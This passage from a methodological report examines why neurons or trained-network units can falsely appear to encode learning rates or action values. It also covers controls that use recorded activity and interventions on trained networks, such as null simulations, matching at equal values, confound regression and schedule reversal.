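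This test gave 41 false positives in 1,000 simulations of an animal that couldn't see the stimulus. When the animal could see it, the test was right in 948. Redrawing each stimulus without regard to the reward that followed is riskier. This shortcut gave 303 false positives in 1,000 when Harris and Miller used it to relate stimuli to the next choice.

The method fails if rewards are deterministic, because the choice and the reward then determine the stimulus, so it cannot be redrawn. Value cannot be redrawn either while past choices and rewards are both fixed, because it depends entirely on them. The researcher can fix the choices and redraw the rewards, but must then favour reward sequences that would have made those choices likely. This requires a model of how the agent chooses, and the test is exact only if that model is correct.

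### The dispute over value neurons in the striatum

These tests matter for a well-known claim in neuroscience that neurons in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia deep in the brain, encode action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as turning left.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with α = 0.1 and regressed the activity of simulated neurons on its two action values. Of the neurons that encoded an action value, 42% met the usual criterion, a significant slope on exactly one of the two values. So did 42% of neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk. Real neurons with no connection to the simulated task also met the criterion, including 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

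They then reanalysed recordings of 214 neurons from the basal ganglia of rats that were learning from rewards. The usual regression classified 32% as action-value neurons, but only 3.6% passed session permutation, and two tests at the 1% level would produce about 2% by chance. The drop is strong evidence that drift inflated the original count. It is not strong evidence that the true number was zero, because in the simulations session permutation detected only 29% of the true action-value neurons, even at the more lenient 5% level.

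Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with their own recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus of 27 rats. They tested for value signals using session permutation, pseudosessions and two forms of phase randomisation. On simulated neurons unrelated to value, all four tests had false-positive rates of about 5%, while ordinary regression exceeded 10%.

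Applied to real neurons, the pseudosession and phase-randomisation tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The session permutation test found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their data because the better side switched after every block of about 40 trials. The values in one session therefore often resembled those in another, and the activity of a true value neuron would correlate with both.

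That argument is reasonable, but Shin and colleagues' validation of their other tests is less convincing. In their simulated neurons, a change in the underlying rate decayed by half within about three trials, whereas Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were concerned with drift over tens of trials. This difference may explain why adding activity from earlier trials to the regression removed the excess false positives in Shin and colleagues' simulations but not in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's. Shin and colleagues' pseudosessions also depended on a fitted model of the rats' behaviour. The session permutation result is therefore their best evidence, although the permutation mixed sessions from rats that may have had different learning rates.

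The two groups analysed different recordings, so both could be right about their own data. Session permutation suggests that some striatal neurons carry a value-related signal, but far fewer than ordinary regression indicates.

It is also unclear whether the signal is action value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action without ever computing values. Of the neurons that encoded this probability, 38% were misclassified as action-value neurons, because noise often hid their relationship with one of the two values. They propose changing the combination of reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a cue for each combination. After learning, an action-value neuron should respond to both the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities, while a neuron that encodes choice probability should respond only to the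 difference.

Shin and colleagues found neurons that responded to the sum of the action values, their difference or both. In rats, the sum had the stronger effect in every area, which is hard to explain if the neurons encode only choice probability. But a neuron that responds to the sum may encode how good the situation is overall, rather than the value of one action.

### Real value units still differ between agents

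A valid test keeps false positives at or below 5% in both slow and fast learners, but it doesn't detect real value units equally often in both. By an approximate calculation, a pseudosession test with 200 trials would detect roughly three-quarters of units like the value unit in the previous section in the slow learner, and almost all of them in the fast one. The number of detected value units would then rise with the learning rate, although both agents have the same units. An ordinary test adds false positives, which are more common in the slow learner, so the total could rise, fall or stay the same with the learning rate, depending on the mix of units.

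A value unit that passes these tests can still falsely appear to encode a parameter, because scores such as explained variance depend on the learning rate. None of the tests compares the unit's activity across agents at equal values, so they can't show whether the unit also encodes the learning rate.

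## Controls that use the activity already recorded

Researchers can use an agent's recorded choices and activity to test for units that only seem to encode a parameter, without running new experiments. They can first use a simulation to estimate how large the problem is likely to be, then compare agents at equal values to test whether a particular unit depends on the parameter.

### Simulate a population without parameter units

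The most general control is to run the whole search on simulated agents whose units encode only trial variables. Any "parameter units" the search finds in these agents are spurious.

1. Simulate each real agent on the real task, using its fitted parameters. Let it make its own choices.
2. Refit the learning model to the simulated choices, and use the refitted parameters from then on. The simulated search then contains the same kind of fitting error as the real one.
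3. Give the simulated agents as many units as the recording has. Each unit encodes value, prediction error, reward or another listed trial variable, with realistic noise, drift and rectification. Gains can vary between agents, but not with the parameter.
4. Run the complete search, including any step that selects units, and count the parameter units.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times or so, and compare the real count with the simulated counts.

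Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend tests of this kind for brain imaging. In one example, people pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button 3 times. The analysis averaged brain activity for each button within each run and trained a linear classifier to tell the averages apart. The classifier seemed to distinguish the buttons across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, which is too early for the blood-flow signal. When they put 10,000 sets of random numbers through the same analysis, 33% gave a significant result instead of the expected 5%. This happened because averages of 3 trials vary more than averages of 12, and the classifier's results reflected that difference. With equal numbers of trials, the rate fell to 5.4%.

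Learning rates produce differences in variance too. A noiseless value unit has the same mean activity in the slow learner (α = 0.1) and the fast learner (α = 0.5) from the earlier sections. But a classifier that labels a trial "fast" whenever activity is more than 0.34 above the mean is right 60% of the time (calculated here).

A simulated search might use 40 agents with learning rates spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, each with 200 trials and independent rewards. Of its 1,000 units, 300 encode value, 300 encode prediction error and 400 encode neither, and each unit's score is its slope on the standardised variable. By an approximate calculation, the search would label almost all the value units, about 200 of the prediction-error units and 20 of the others as parameter units at the 5% level. That is more than 500 units, although none encodes a parameter and chance alone would produce 50.

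With raw slopes, most of these false positives disappear, but the rate for value units is still about 7% rather than 5%. The excess remains because slow learners' slopes are noisier, and an ordinary correlation test assumes equal noise in every agent. Few researchers would think to look for this small error, but it would show up in the simulation.

The real count should be compared with the whole distribution of simulated counts, not just their average. All the value units in one agent track the same values, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together, which makes the count vary much more than it would if the units were independent. A real count above 95% of the simulated ones suggests that the recording contains something besides the listed trial variables, but it doesn't show which units are responsible.

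The researcher can measure the search's power by adding true parameter units to the simulation and counting how many the search finds. Suppose a unit's baseline varies between agents for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 40 agents, the unit's activity would have to shift by about 0.5 between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 for the search to detect it 80% of the time (calculated here). This shift is nearly as large as the standard deviation of value in the fast learner, so a search that finds nothing could easily have missed a weaker effect. Units such as αδ, in which the parameter changes the gain instead of the baseline, are also worth adding.

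### Calculate each agent's own trial variables

The next step is to calculate value and prediction error for every trial with the agent's own parameters rather than a learning rate shared by all agents. Hierarchical fitting, which combines each agent's data with information about the whole group, is a common compromise when individual fits are noisy. Katahira and Toyama warn that it pulls every estimate towards the group mean, so the problem with a shared rate remains in a weaker form.

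In Katahira and Toyama's example, with true learning rates of 0.2 and 0.4, the shared rate gave slopes of 0.77 and 1.17 on negative value. If hierarchical fitting pulled both estimates halfway to the mean, to 0.25 and 0.35, the slopes would be 0.88 and 1.08 (our calculation), so about half of the false difference would remain. Fitting patients and controls as two separate populations avoids this, but Katahira and Toyama note that it can exaggerate the difference in learning rates. They recommend reporting the neural results under several fitting methods.

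Fitting each agent individually can make a unit's slopes correlate with the estimated learning rate even when the agents are identical, because the same fitting error affects both. For example, if every agent has a true learning rate of 0.3 but the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.4, Katahira and Toyama's formula gives a unit that copies value an expected slope of 1.23 in an agent with an estimate of 0.2 and 0.83 in one with an estimate of 0.4. The slopes therefore correlate negatively with the estimated learning rate.

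One solution is to split the session. The researcher estimates one learning rate from half the blocks to calculate the values, then estimates another from the remaining blocks to compare agents. The errors in the two estimates are then roughly independent. If the researcher set the learning rate of an artificial agent, there is no fitting error.

The learning model also has to be right. *Using reinforcement learning models in social neuroscience* (Zhang, Lengersdorff and colleagues, 2020) recommends posterior predictive checks, which test whether simulations from the fitted model reproduce the observed behaviour. It also suggests setting initial values halfway between the possible outcomes, such as 0.5 when rewards are 1 or 0. Katahira and Toyama propose training a recurrent network to predict the same choices. If the network's predictions depend on past choices and rewards in ways the model's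 don't, the model is missing something. The network can't replace the model, because it doesn't provide explicit values or prediction errors.

Different agents may also use different strategies. Schaaf and colleagues suggest assigning each agent to its best-fitting strategy and fitting parameters within each strategy group. They caution that comparing models only identifies the best of the models tested, which may not include the true one.

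Researchers should keep value and prediction error in the same native units, such as points or dollars, rather than standardising them. If utility is curved, they can check whether the result holds after converting values back into money. If an artificial agent outputs its own value estimate, they can use that estimate instead of reconstructing one from choices.

### Model activity trial by trial

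The researcher can now test for the parameter and the trial variable together:

activity = b₀ + b₁V + b₂θ + b₃Vθ + agent's own offset + noise

θ is the behavioural parameter. The coefficient b₂ measures how much activity changes with the parameter when V is zero, and b₃ measures how much the parameter changes the coding gain. Both are zero for a unit that only copies value, even if values vary more in some agents than in others. For a unit whose activity is αδ, the same regression with δ in place of V gives b₃ = 1.

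Value must have the same zero point in every agent. Many researchers subtract each agent's own mean, which can create a false b₂. In the earlier example of 20-trial blocks, mean value was 0.36m in a slow learner and 0.90m in a fast one, where m is the mean reward. Subtracting these means would make a unit that copies value appear to have a baseline 0.54m higher in the fast learner.

Each agent has only one value of θ, so agents, not trials, are the unit of replication. Suppose 20 agents each provide 200 trials with a noise variance of 1, and a unit's baseline varies between agents with a standard deviation of 0.3. A regression that treats the 4,000 trials as independent would give a falsely significant b₂ 64% of the time (calculated here). The simplest solution is to fit an intercept and a slope for each agent, then test whether these 20 pairs of numbers depend on θ. Likewise, 1,000 episodes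 from one trained network can't show that a result holds for other networks.

A significant b₃ can have other explanations. One is normalised coding, so the researcher should repeat the regression with value divided by its standard deviation. Schaaf and colleagues point out that in brain imaging, a brief response that lasts twice as long looks almost the same as one that is twice as strong. An apparent difference in gain could therefore be a difference in duration.

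### Why linear adjustment can fail

The regression fits activity as a straight-line function of value. It therefore removes none of the artefact from the rectified unit described earlier, which is active only when value is above its mean.

The unit's activity is max(0, x), where x is value minus its mean. This equals ½x + ½|x|. Regressing out x removes the first term, but the second is uncorrelated with x and remains. The second term averages 0.09 in the slow learner and 0.23 in the fast one. These averages equal the unit's original means, so the adjustment removes none of the difference in mean activity between the two learners.

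The interaction term doesn't help either, because the regression slope is 0.5 in both agents. In both, the unit's activity is 0.2 when value is 0.2 above the mean and zero when value is below the mean. But in the regression, the parameter would appear to raise the unit's baseline by 0.14 and leave its gain unchanged, so the unit would look like a textbook example of one that encodes the parameter.

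Adding nonlinear terms to the regression can fix this if they fit the unit's response well. Here, adding |x| would work perfectly. In practice, researchers rarely know the shape of the response, so directly comparing agents at equal values is safer.

### Compare agents at equal values

This comparison follows from the definition of a parameter unit, and it doesn't assume any particular shape of response:

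1. Divide the range of value into narrow bins, with the same boundaries for every agent.
2. Average the unit's activity in each bin, separately for each agent.
3. Keep only the bins in which every agent has enough trials, say ten.
4. Within each remaining bin, measure how activity changes with the parameter across agents. Average the results over bins, with the same weights for every agent.

Wide bins remove only part of the artefact, because the fast learner's values lie further from the mean within each bin. With a single bin for everything above the mean, average value differs between the slow and fast learners by 0.28. In a bin from 0.2 to 0.3 above the mean, it differs by only 0.003 (both differences calculated here for normally distributed values).

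The main drawback is lost data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* discusses the same problem in studies that match men and women on strength, where matching discards much of the data at the extremes. This reduces power and narrows the range the results cover. With 200 trials per agent, bins 0.1 wide and a minimum of ten trials, the slow and fast learners share a range of about 0.4 on either side of the mean. The comparison then discards about 8% of the slow learner's trials and 49% of the fast learner's.

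The comparison can't test how units respond outside the shared range. The earlier unit with a threshold of 0.5 above the mean is silent in every shared bin, so the difference between the agents disappears. But the slow learner has only about three trials above that threshold, too few to determine whether the unit responds the same way in both agents when it is active.

The researcher can weight the trials, instead of using bins, so that value has the same distribution in every agent. The weights should make the wider distribution resemble the narrower one. Weighting the fast learner's 200 trials to resemble the slow learner's leaves the equivalent of about 108 trials (calculated here, ignoring the correlation between successive trials). Weighting the slow learner's trials to resemble the fast learner's would give a few extreme trials very large weights, and the variance of the weights is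 infinite in theory.

A slow and a fast learner can reach the same value through different reward histories. When value is 0.2 above its mean in both learners, the reward two trials earlier was on average 0.34 above its mean in the slow learner and 0.15 above in the fast one (derived here for independent rewards). A unit that encodes that earlier reward would therefore differ between the learners at equal value, and would be wrongly classified as a parameter unit.

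Matching on recent rewards as well would solve this, but each new variable leaves fewer trials per bin. In the fast learner, the last two rewards account for 94% of the variance in value, so matching on them leaves little variation in value. A reasonable compromise is to match on value first, then check whether adding recent rewards one at a time removes any remaining difference.

The comparison also depends on the calculated values, so errors in the fitted learning rate make the matching less exact. Running the same comparison on the simulated null population shows how much of the artefact remains.

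### Adjusting for spread across agents

Including the standard deviation of each agent's values as a covariate when correlating the unit score with the parameter can fail in two opposite ways.

The first is measurement error. Suppose a parameter affects a unit score only through the spread of value, and that spread has a correlation of 0.9 with both. The parameter and the score then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the researcher measures spread perfectly, adjusting for it reduces the correlation to zero. But suppose the measurement has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance reflects true differences in spread. Its correlation with the parameter and the score falls to 0.9 × √0.7 = 0.753, and the partial correlation between parameter and score is

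(0.81 − 0.753²) / (1 − 0.753²) = 0.56

With 40 agents, this correlation would be significant at p < 0.001, although the parameter has no direct effect on the score. Even if the measure of spread had a reliability of 0.9, the partial correlation would be 0.30. The researcher can estimate reliability by measuring spread separately in two halves of the session, then use the estimate to correct the correlations before adjusting for spread. With few agents, the reliability estimate may be poor, which would make the correction inaccurate.

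The opposite problem is over-adjustment. If the parameter and the measured spread are almost the same variable, the regression can't separate their effects. Katahira and Toyama give the standard formula: when two regressors correlate at r, the variance of each slope grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). Schaaf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between outcome sensitivity and the variance of prediction error. At that correlation, the variance of each slope is about 17 times as large, and the standard error about four times as large.

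This adjustment can easily hide a unit that does encode the parameter. If the expected test statistic was 5 before the adjustment, it drops to 1.2, and the chance of detecting the unit falls from almost 100% to about 23% (calculated here). When learning rates are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 and rewards are independent, the correlation between learning rate and the long-run standard deviation of value exceeds 0.99, so adjusting for that standard deviation increases the variance of the estimated learning-rate effect at least 50-fold. A null result after such an adjustment is very weak evidence against a parameter unit.

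Comparing agents at equal values largely avoids this problem. The slow and fast learners' standard deviations may differ by a factor of 2.5, but both have many trials on which value is close to its mean.

### Chase's derivative regressor

Chase (2023), in *A novel technique for delineating the effect of variation in the learning rate*, proposes a different way to deal with an inaccurate learning rate in brain imaging. Chase calculates everyone's prediction errors with the same rate, 0.45 in the main simulations, and adds a second regressor for how quickly these errors change from trial to trial. If a person's true rate differs from 0.45, the second regressor should absorb some of the mismatch. The idea resembles a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its value at one point plus a correction based on its slope.

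Chase simulated 5,000 people with learning rates from 0.2 to 0.7 and outcome sensitivities from 0.75 to 1.25. The slope on prediction error varied mainly with outcome sensitivity (t = 121) but also with the learning rate (t = 35). The slope on the derivative closely followed the learning rate (t = 395) and was not significantly related to outcome sensitivity.

The derivative slope is useful for estimating the learning rate behind a neural signal, but it would backfire as a control for spurious parameter units. The simulated signal contained only prediction error, yet its derivative slope correlated strongly with the learning rate. A researcher who used that slope as the unit score would mistake an ordinary prediction-error unit for a parameter unit.

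The main slope also varied with the learning rate, even after the derivative was included. Chase standardised each person's regressors, which may explain part of this variation.

The method also needs a lot of data. With realistic imaging noise and two runs of 100 trials, agreement between the runs (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.27 for the prediction-error slope and 0.17 for the derivative slope. Under a standard criterion that penalises extra regressors, the model with the derivative did better for 1–2% of simulated people with 25 to 100 trials and for 12% with 400.

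The derivative could still serve as a check on the fitted learning rates. If the researcher calculates prediction errors with each agent's own rate and that rate is correct, the derivative slope of a pure prediction-error unit should be about zero in every agent. A slope that consistently differs from zero would suggest that the unit follows a different learning rate from the one that fits the agent's choices. Chase suggests looking for brain regions that show this difference, since some theories propose separate fast and slow learning systems.

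### Confounds in decoding analyses

Some researchers train a decoder to predict the parameter from many units at once. The decoder can rely on the spread of value, as a single-unit search can, and the usual corrections also have problems.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested two ways to control for a confound by predicting gender from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. First, they selected a subset of people in which brain size and gender were unrelated. This made decoding look too accurate, because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Second, they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before training, which made accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance. This downward bias disappeared when they did the regression within each fold of the cross-validation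 instead. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More and colleagues) also favours regression within folds, but reports mixed results when the new data differed systematically from the training data.

For a search across agents, this means holding out whole agents and estimating the correction only from the others. Selecting agents so that learning rate and spread are unrelated could produce the upward bias that Snoek and colleagues found. It is less clear whether selecting trials at equal values could also produce it, which is another reason to test that comparison on the null population.

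Splitting the data for cross-validation can also undo matching. In another example from Görgen and colleagues, two conditions appeared equally often in first and second position across four runs, and activity depended only on position. An ordinary t-test correctly found no difference between the conditions. But holding out one run at a time left the training runs unbalanced, and the classifier got every test trial wrong. Therefore, if a researcher matches slow and fast learners in pairs, both members of a pair should stay in the same fold.

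Regression within folds still removes only the confound effects that the regression can model. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) show in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* that a decoder can learn information about a confound that regression fails to remove from the individual inputs. For example, regression leaves ½|x| in the rectified unit's activity, and a decoder can use it to estimate the spread of value. They propose adjusting the decoder's predictions instead of its inputs, by measuring how much of its performance the confounds can explain. This catches nonlinear leaks, but it still adjusts across agents, so measurement error and over-adjustment affect it too.

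The choice of score also affects whether a confound averages out across people. *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* discusses this problem for measures that have no direction, such as decoding accuracy. If a confound raises activity in some people and lowers it in others, the effects roughly cancel when researchers average the activity. They don't cancel when researchers average accuracy, because a difference in either direction improves decoding.

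*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* gives a way to check a correction, based on the approach of Görgen and colleagues. Besides predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans, the researchers tried to predict the confounds, sex and recruitment site, from the scans, and alcohol misuse from the confounds. Similarly, one can test whether the corrected activity still predicts the spread of value, and whether spread alone predicts the parameter. If both predictions succeed, the decoder may still be relying on spread.

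### Choosing between the controls

The simulation tests the whole search and the comparison at equal values tests individual units, so they complement each other. The table lists the strengths and weaknesses of each control.

| Control | What it removes or reveals | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated null population | Reveals the number of false parameter units to expect from the whole search | Trial variables missing from the list; which individual units are spurious | Computing time; a realistic model of the task and the units |
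| Each agent's own parameters, native scale | Removes false differences from a shared learning rate or from standardising | Errors in the learning model; fitting errors that affect both the slope and the parameter | Noisier estimates; fewer trials per estimate if the session is split |
| Trial-by-trial regression with interaction | Removes the effect of spread for units with a straight-line response | Rectified and other curved responses | Enough agents, since trials don't count as replications |
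| Comparison at equal values | Removes the effect of spread for any shape of response | Values outside the shared range; differences in recent history | Many discarded trials, especially from agents with widely varying values |
| Adjustment for spread across agents | Removes the effect of spread if the measurement is accurate | Much of the artefact if reliability is low | Very low power if spread and parameter are nearly the same |
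| Chase's derivative regressor | Reveals which learning rate a signal follows | Spurious parameter units, which it can create | Many trials; low reliability |
| Confound regression within folds | Removes straight-line effects of a confound before decoding | Nonlinear information about the confound | Less training data, because whole agents are held out |
| Adjustment of decoder predictions | Separates performance that the confounds explain from the rest, including nonlinear effects | Confounds that the researcher has not measured, or has measured poorly | Low power if the confound and the parameter are nearly the same |

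## Controls that need new runs of a trained network

A researcher who has the trained network can run it again on chosen rewards, force its choices, restore a saved state or change the activity of a single unit. The researcher can therefore test units on trials that rarely or never occur in recorded data.

### Reversing the artefact with a second schedule

Prediction errors vary more in faster learners when rewards are independent, and less when rewards drift slowly, provided that learning rates stay below about 0.5. Running the same agents under both schedules therefore separates a unit that copies prediction error from one that carries the learning rate:

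1. Simulate the agents under several schedules, and choose two for which the expected artefact has opposite signs across the agents' range of learning rates.
2. Restore each agent to the same saved state before each schedule, so that nothing it learned under one affects the other.
3. Calculate the same unit score under both schedules, leaving out the early trials.
4. Fit the learning rate separately under each schedule to check that it stayed the same.

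The table shows the mean activity of four noiseless units, calculated for this report. The drifting schedule is the slow drift from Wilson and Niv's main example.

| Unit's activity | Independent, α = 0.1 | Independent, α = 0.5 | Drifting, α = 0.1 | Drifting, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, or zero if negative | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Value above its mean, or zero if below | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
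| Learning rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prediction error (as in the first row) plus 0.2α | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The trend reverses for the prediction-error unit and for the last unit, which carries both prediction error and the learning rate. It stays the same for the unit that carries only the learning rate. A reversal therefore shows that the artefact is present and large, but doesn't rule out a weaker parameter signal in the same unit.

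The sizes of the two trends can reveal that weaker signal. Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the activity of the mixed unit rises by 0.13 under independent rewards and falls by 0.08 under drift. For a pure prediction-error unit with a gain of 1, the changes would be +0.05 and −0.16. Both observed changes are 0.08 higher, which is the amount that 0.2α adds. This calculation assumes the unit's gain is the same under both schedules.

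This test also detects normalised coding. If a unit divides each prediction error by the agent's standard deviation, its raw slope falls from 0.97 in the slow learner to 0.87 in the fast learner under independent rewards, but rises from 0.55 to 0.71 under drift.

The artefact under independent rewards is small, so the test needs long runs. With 40 agents, the trend in the prediction-error unit would be only about two standard errors from zero after 200 trials each, but more than six after 2,000 trials each (both figures calculated here).

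Drift does not reverse the trend for the value unit, and no other schedule would. To see why, split the reward sequence into waves of different frequencies. Learning passes each wave on to the value, but multiplies its variance by

α² / [α² + 2(1 − α)(1 − cos ω)]

where ω is the frequency of the wave. This factor never falls as α rises, whatever the frequency. The long-run variance of value therefore can't fall with the learning rate under any stationary schedule whose rewards arrive regardless of choice (derived here).

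For value units, the researcher can reverse the trend in mean activity instead. Suppose a long run without reward brings every agent's value to 0, and then a 20-trial block gives a reward of 1 on every trial. Mean value in the block is 0.36 for a learner with α = 0.05 and 0.90 for one with α = 0.5. If the agents instead start at a value of 1 and the block has no rewards, the means are 0.64 and 0.10. A unit that copies value is therefore more active in the fast learner in the first block and less active in the second.

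A researcher can also choose a schedule that gives two agents the same spread of prediction errors. If the random step in the drifting mean has a standard deviation 0.30 times that of the reward noise, instead of 0.7 times, the variance of the prediction error is 1.45 for both α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 (calculated here). If a unit's activity still varies more in one of these agents than in the other, the spread of prediction errors can't be the cause. Agents with α between these two values have a variance up to 8% lower.

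### Why identical rewards are not enough

A simpler control is to record one sequence of choices and rewards and replay it to every agent. This removes differences that arise because agents choose differently. For example, the cautious and the bold gambler from the earlier section would receive equally variable rewards.

But replay leaves the artefact from the learning rate unchanged. The variance formulas are for rewards that don't depend on what the agent does, so they apply to replay. Two agents with different learning rates still have different values and prediction errors from the second trial onwards, even if they receive the same rewards.

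Adjusting the rewards so that two agents with different learning rates have the same values on every trial doesn't solve the problem either, because their prediction errors will then differ unless they are all zero.

They can match on a single trial, however, and a researcher can arrange as many of these trials as needed:

1. Give every agent the same constant reward m until its value has settled at m. The slow learner (α = 0.1) needs 44 trials to cover 99% of the distance, and the fast learner (α = 0.5) needs 7.
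2. Save the agent's state.
3. Deliver a different reward, such as m + 1, and record the unit. Value is now m and the prediction error is 1 in both agents.
4. Restore the saved state and repeat with another reward.

Testing five rewards at each of five value levels gives 25 combinations, which take 245 trials per agent with saved states and 1,125 without them. A unit that tracks only value and prediction error has the same 25 responses in both agents, even if it is rectified. The agents' recent rewards are also identical, so a unit that encodes the reward from two trials earlier can't cause a false difference between them. That could happen when the researcher matched recorded trials on value alone.

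The method depends on the network behaving normally during a long run of constant rewards. If the network was trained on noisy rewards, its training may never have included such a run. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, constant rewards can also only bring the agents' values near 0 or 1. To reach a value of 0.5, the researcher would have to search for a different reward sequence for each agent.

### Agents that adapt their learning rate

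The agents discussed so far each had one learning rate, but in the volatility task of *Learning to reinforcement learn*, a single network seemed to change its learning rate to suit the episode.

The network chose between two arms that gave a reward with probabilities p and 1 − p. The value of p jumped often in some episodes and rarely in others. Each episode lasted 100 trials, and the network could tell the type of episode only from its own rewards. The researchers compared several versions of the Rescorla–Wagner model and found that the model fitted the network's choices better when its learning rate could differ between blocks of episodes. Adding a rate of random lapses improved the fit further, which they took as a sign that the network was not exactly a Rescorla–Wagner learner.

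The type of episode, the fitted learning rate and the statistics of the rewards therefore changed together. A unit whose activity differs between calm and volatile episodes could encode the learning rate, an estimate of volatility, or just value or prediction error.

Suppose the reward probability p switches between 0.1 and 0.9, with a 2% chance of switching per trial in calm episodes and 10% in volatile ones. The variance of the prediction error on one arm is then 40% higher in volatile episodes for a learner that keeps its learning rate α at 0.5, and 52% higher for a learner that raises α from 0.3 to 0.6. Both figures were calculated here, assuming that rewards arrive regardless of choice. Most of the difference in a prediction-error unit between calm and volatile episodes would therefore come from the rewards, not the change in learning rate.

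The weights of this network were frozen during the test, so any change in its learning rate had to come from its activity. Some units, alone or together, must carry information that sets the rate. But in agents that trained separately or have a learning rate written into their code, the rate may exist only in the weights or the code, so a search for parameter units could correctly find none.

A researcher can separate the learning rate from the reward statistics by using a shared test segment. The network first plays either a calm or a volatile stretch, then receives the same choices and rewards in both cases. The researcher does this by overwriting the last action and last reward that the network receives as inputs. Differences in value left over from the first stretch fade quickly, with 3% remaining after ten trials at α = 0.3. If the network's learning rate changes more slowly than that,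 a unit that encodes the learning rate will still differ between the two cases. Different learning rates also produce new differences in value during the segment, so the comparison should use trials on which the two values are close.

A unit that seems to encode the learning rate may still be encoding volatility instead. Making individual rewards noisier while holding volatility fixed can separate the two, because an ideal learner would lower its learning rate. A unit that encodes the learning rate should track that decrease. This test requires a network trained on tasks in which noise and volatility varied independently, so that training favored distinguishing them.

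The test with two schedules is also harder to interpret if agents raise their learning rates when rewards drift, because a unit that truly encodes learning rate then changes too. In that case, the researcher should use the learning rates fitted under each schedule to predict the artefact.

### What interventions can show

A unit doesn't necessarily encode the learning rate just because amplifying it raises the agent's fitted learning rate. The update rule multiplies the learning rate by the prediction error, so amplifying a unit that encodes prediction error can have the same effect. Changing a unit's activity and watching the agent's behaviour therefore can't always distinguish the two, though it seems like the most direct test.

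Suppose a unit carries the prediction error, and the researcher multiplies its activity by c. The update becomes

V(t+1) = V(t) + α · cδ(t) = V(t) + (cα)δ(t)

The agent now behaves like one with a learning rate of cα. With α = 0.2 and c = 2, any fit to its choices will return 0.4, even though the unit encodes only prediction error. If only a fraction w of the update passes through the unit, the fitted rate is α(1 − w + wc).

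The same happens with value and the inverse temperature. If the researcher multiplies the value signal that the choice depends on by a factor c, the softmax rule contains βc(V_A − V_B), and the fitted inverse temperature is cβ instead of β.

In many agents, the prediction error depends on the same value signal. Multiplying the signal everywhere then gives δ = r − cV. Writing U for cV, the update becomes

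U(t+1) = U(t) + cα[r(t) − U(t)]

The choice also depends on U, so the agent behaves as if its learning rate were cα and its inverse temperature were unchanged. Amplifying a value unit can therefore look like changing the learning rate. The table, derived for this report, lists the possibilities for agents whose values start at zero.

| Signal multiplied by c | Fitted learning rate | Fitted inverse temperature |
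|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | cα | β |
| Value, for choice only | α | cβ |
| Value, for the prediction error only | cα | β/c |
| Value, for both | cα | β |
| Reward | α | cβ |

Researchers can make the same mistake with risk aversion. Suppose separate units carry positive and negative prediction errors, and a researcher doubles the negative errors. A risk-neutral agent then undervalues gambles, like the earlier agent with a higher learning rate for negative errors, although nothing in it represents risk aversion.

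Other interventions are more informative. Adding a constant b to the prediction error gives

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[r(t) + b − V(t)]

Adding a constant b to a unit that carries prediction error makes the learned value settle at the mean reward plus b but leaves the learning rate the same, whereas adding b to a unit that carries the learning rate changes that rate. These effects are easiest to tell apart in long blocks. In the first few trials, values that are heading for a higher level also rise faster, which could make the fitted learning rate too high.

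A sharper test is to hold the unit constant at its average activity in another agent. If the unit encodes the learning rate α, the agent should keep learning, but at the other agent's rate. If it encodes the prediction error, the value changes by the same amount on every trial regardless of the reward, so learning fails.

| What the unit carries | Multiply by c | Add b | Hold at another agent's average |
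|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Learning rate becomes cα | Learning rate becomes α + b | Agent learns at the other agent's rate |
| Prediction error | Learning rate becomes cα | Learned values shift by b | Agent stops learning from rewards |
| One option's value, for choice only | Choices depend more or less on that option's value | Constant bias towards or away from the option | Choices no longer follow that option's value |

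Ablation should fix the unit at its average activity rather than at zero. Setting either a learning-rate unit or a prediction-error unit to zero stops learning, so zero ablation, the most common form, can't distinguish them.

Copying the other agent's activity trial by trial would also be a mistake. Suppose both agents receive the same choices and rewards, and the researcher replaces the slow learner's prediction errors with the fast learner's. Each error is still multiplied by the slow learner's rate of 0.1 instead of the fast learner's 0.5, so the slow learner's values follow the same path as the fast learner's at one-fifth of the amplitude. A fit to the slow learner's choice probabilities would return a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of β/5 (derived here). Copying the unit's activity would therefore seem to transfer the fast learner's learning rate, although the unit carries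 only prediction error.

Holding a unit constant can also miss real parameter signals. The agent may barely change if other units carry the same information. If the unit carries the learning rate multiplied by the prediction error (αδ), holding it constant stops learning, just as it does for an ordinary prediction-error unit, so the result can't distinguish the two.

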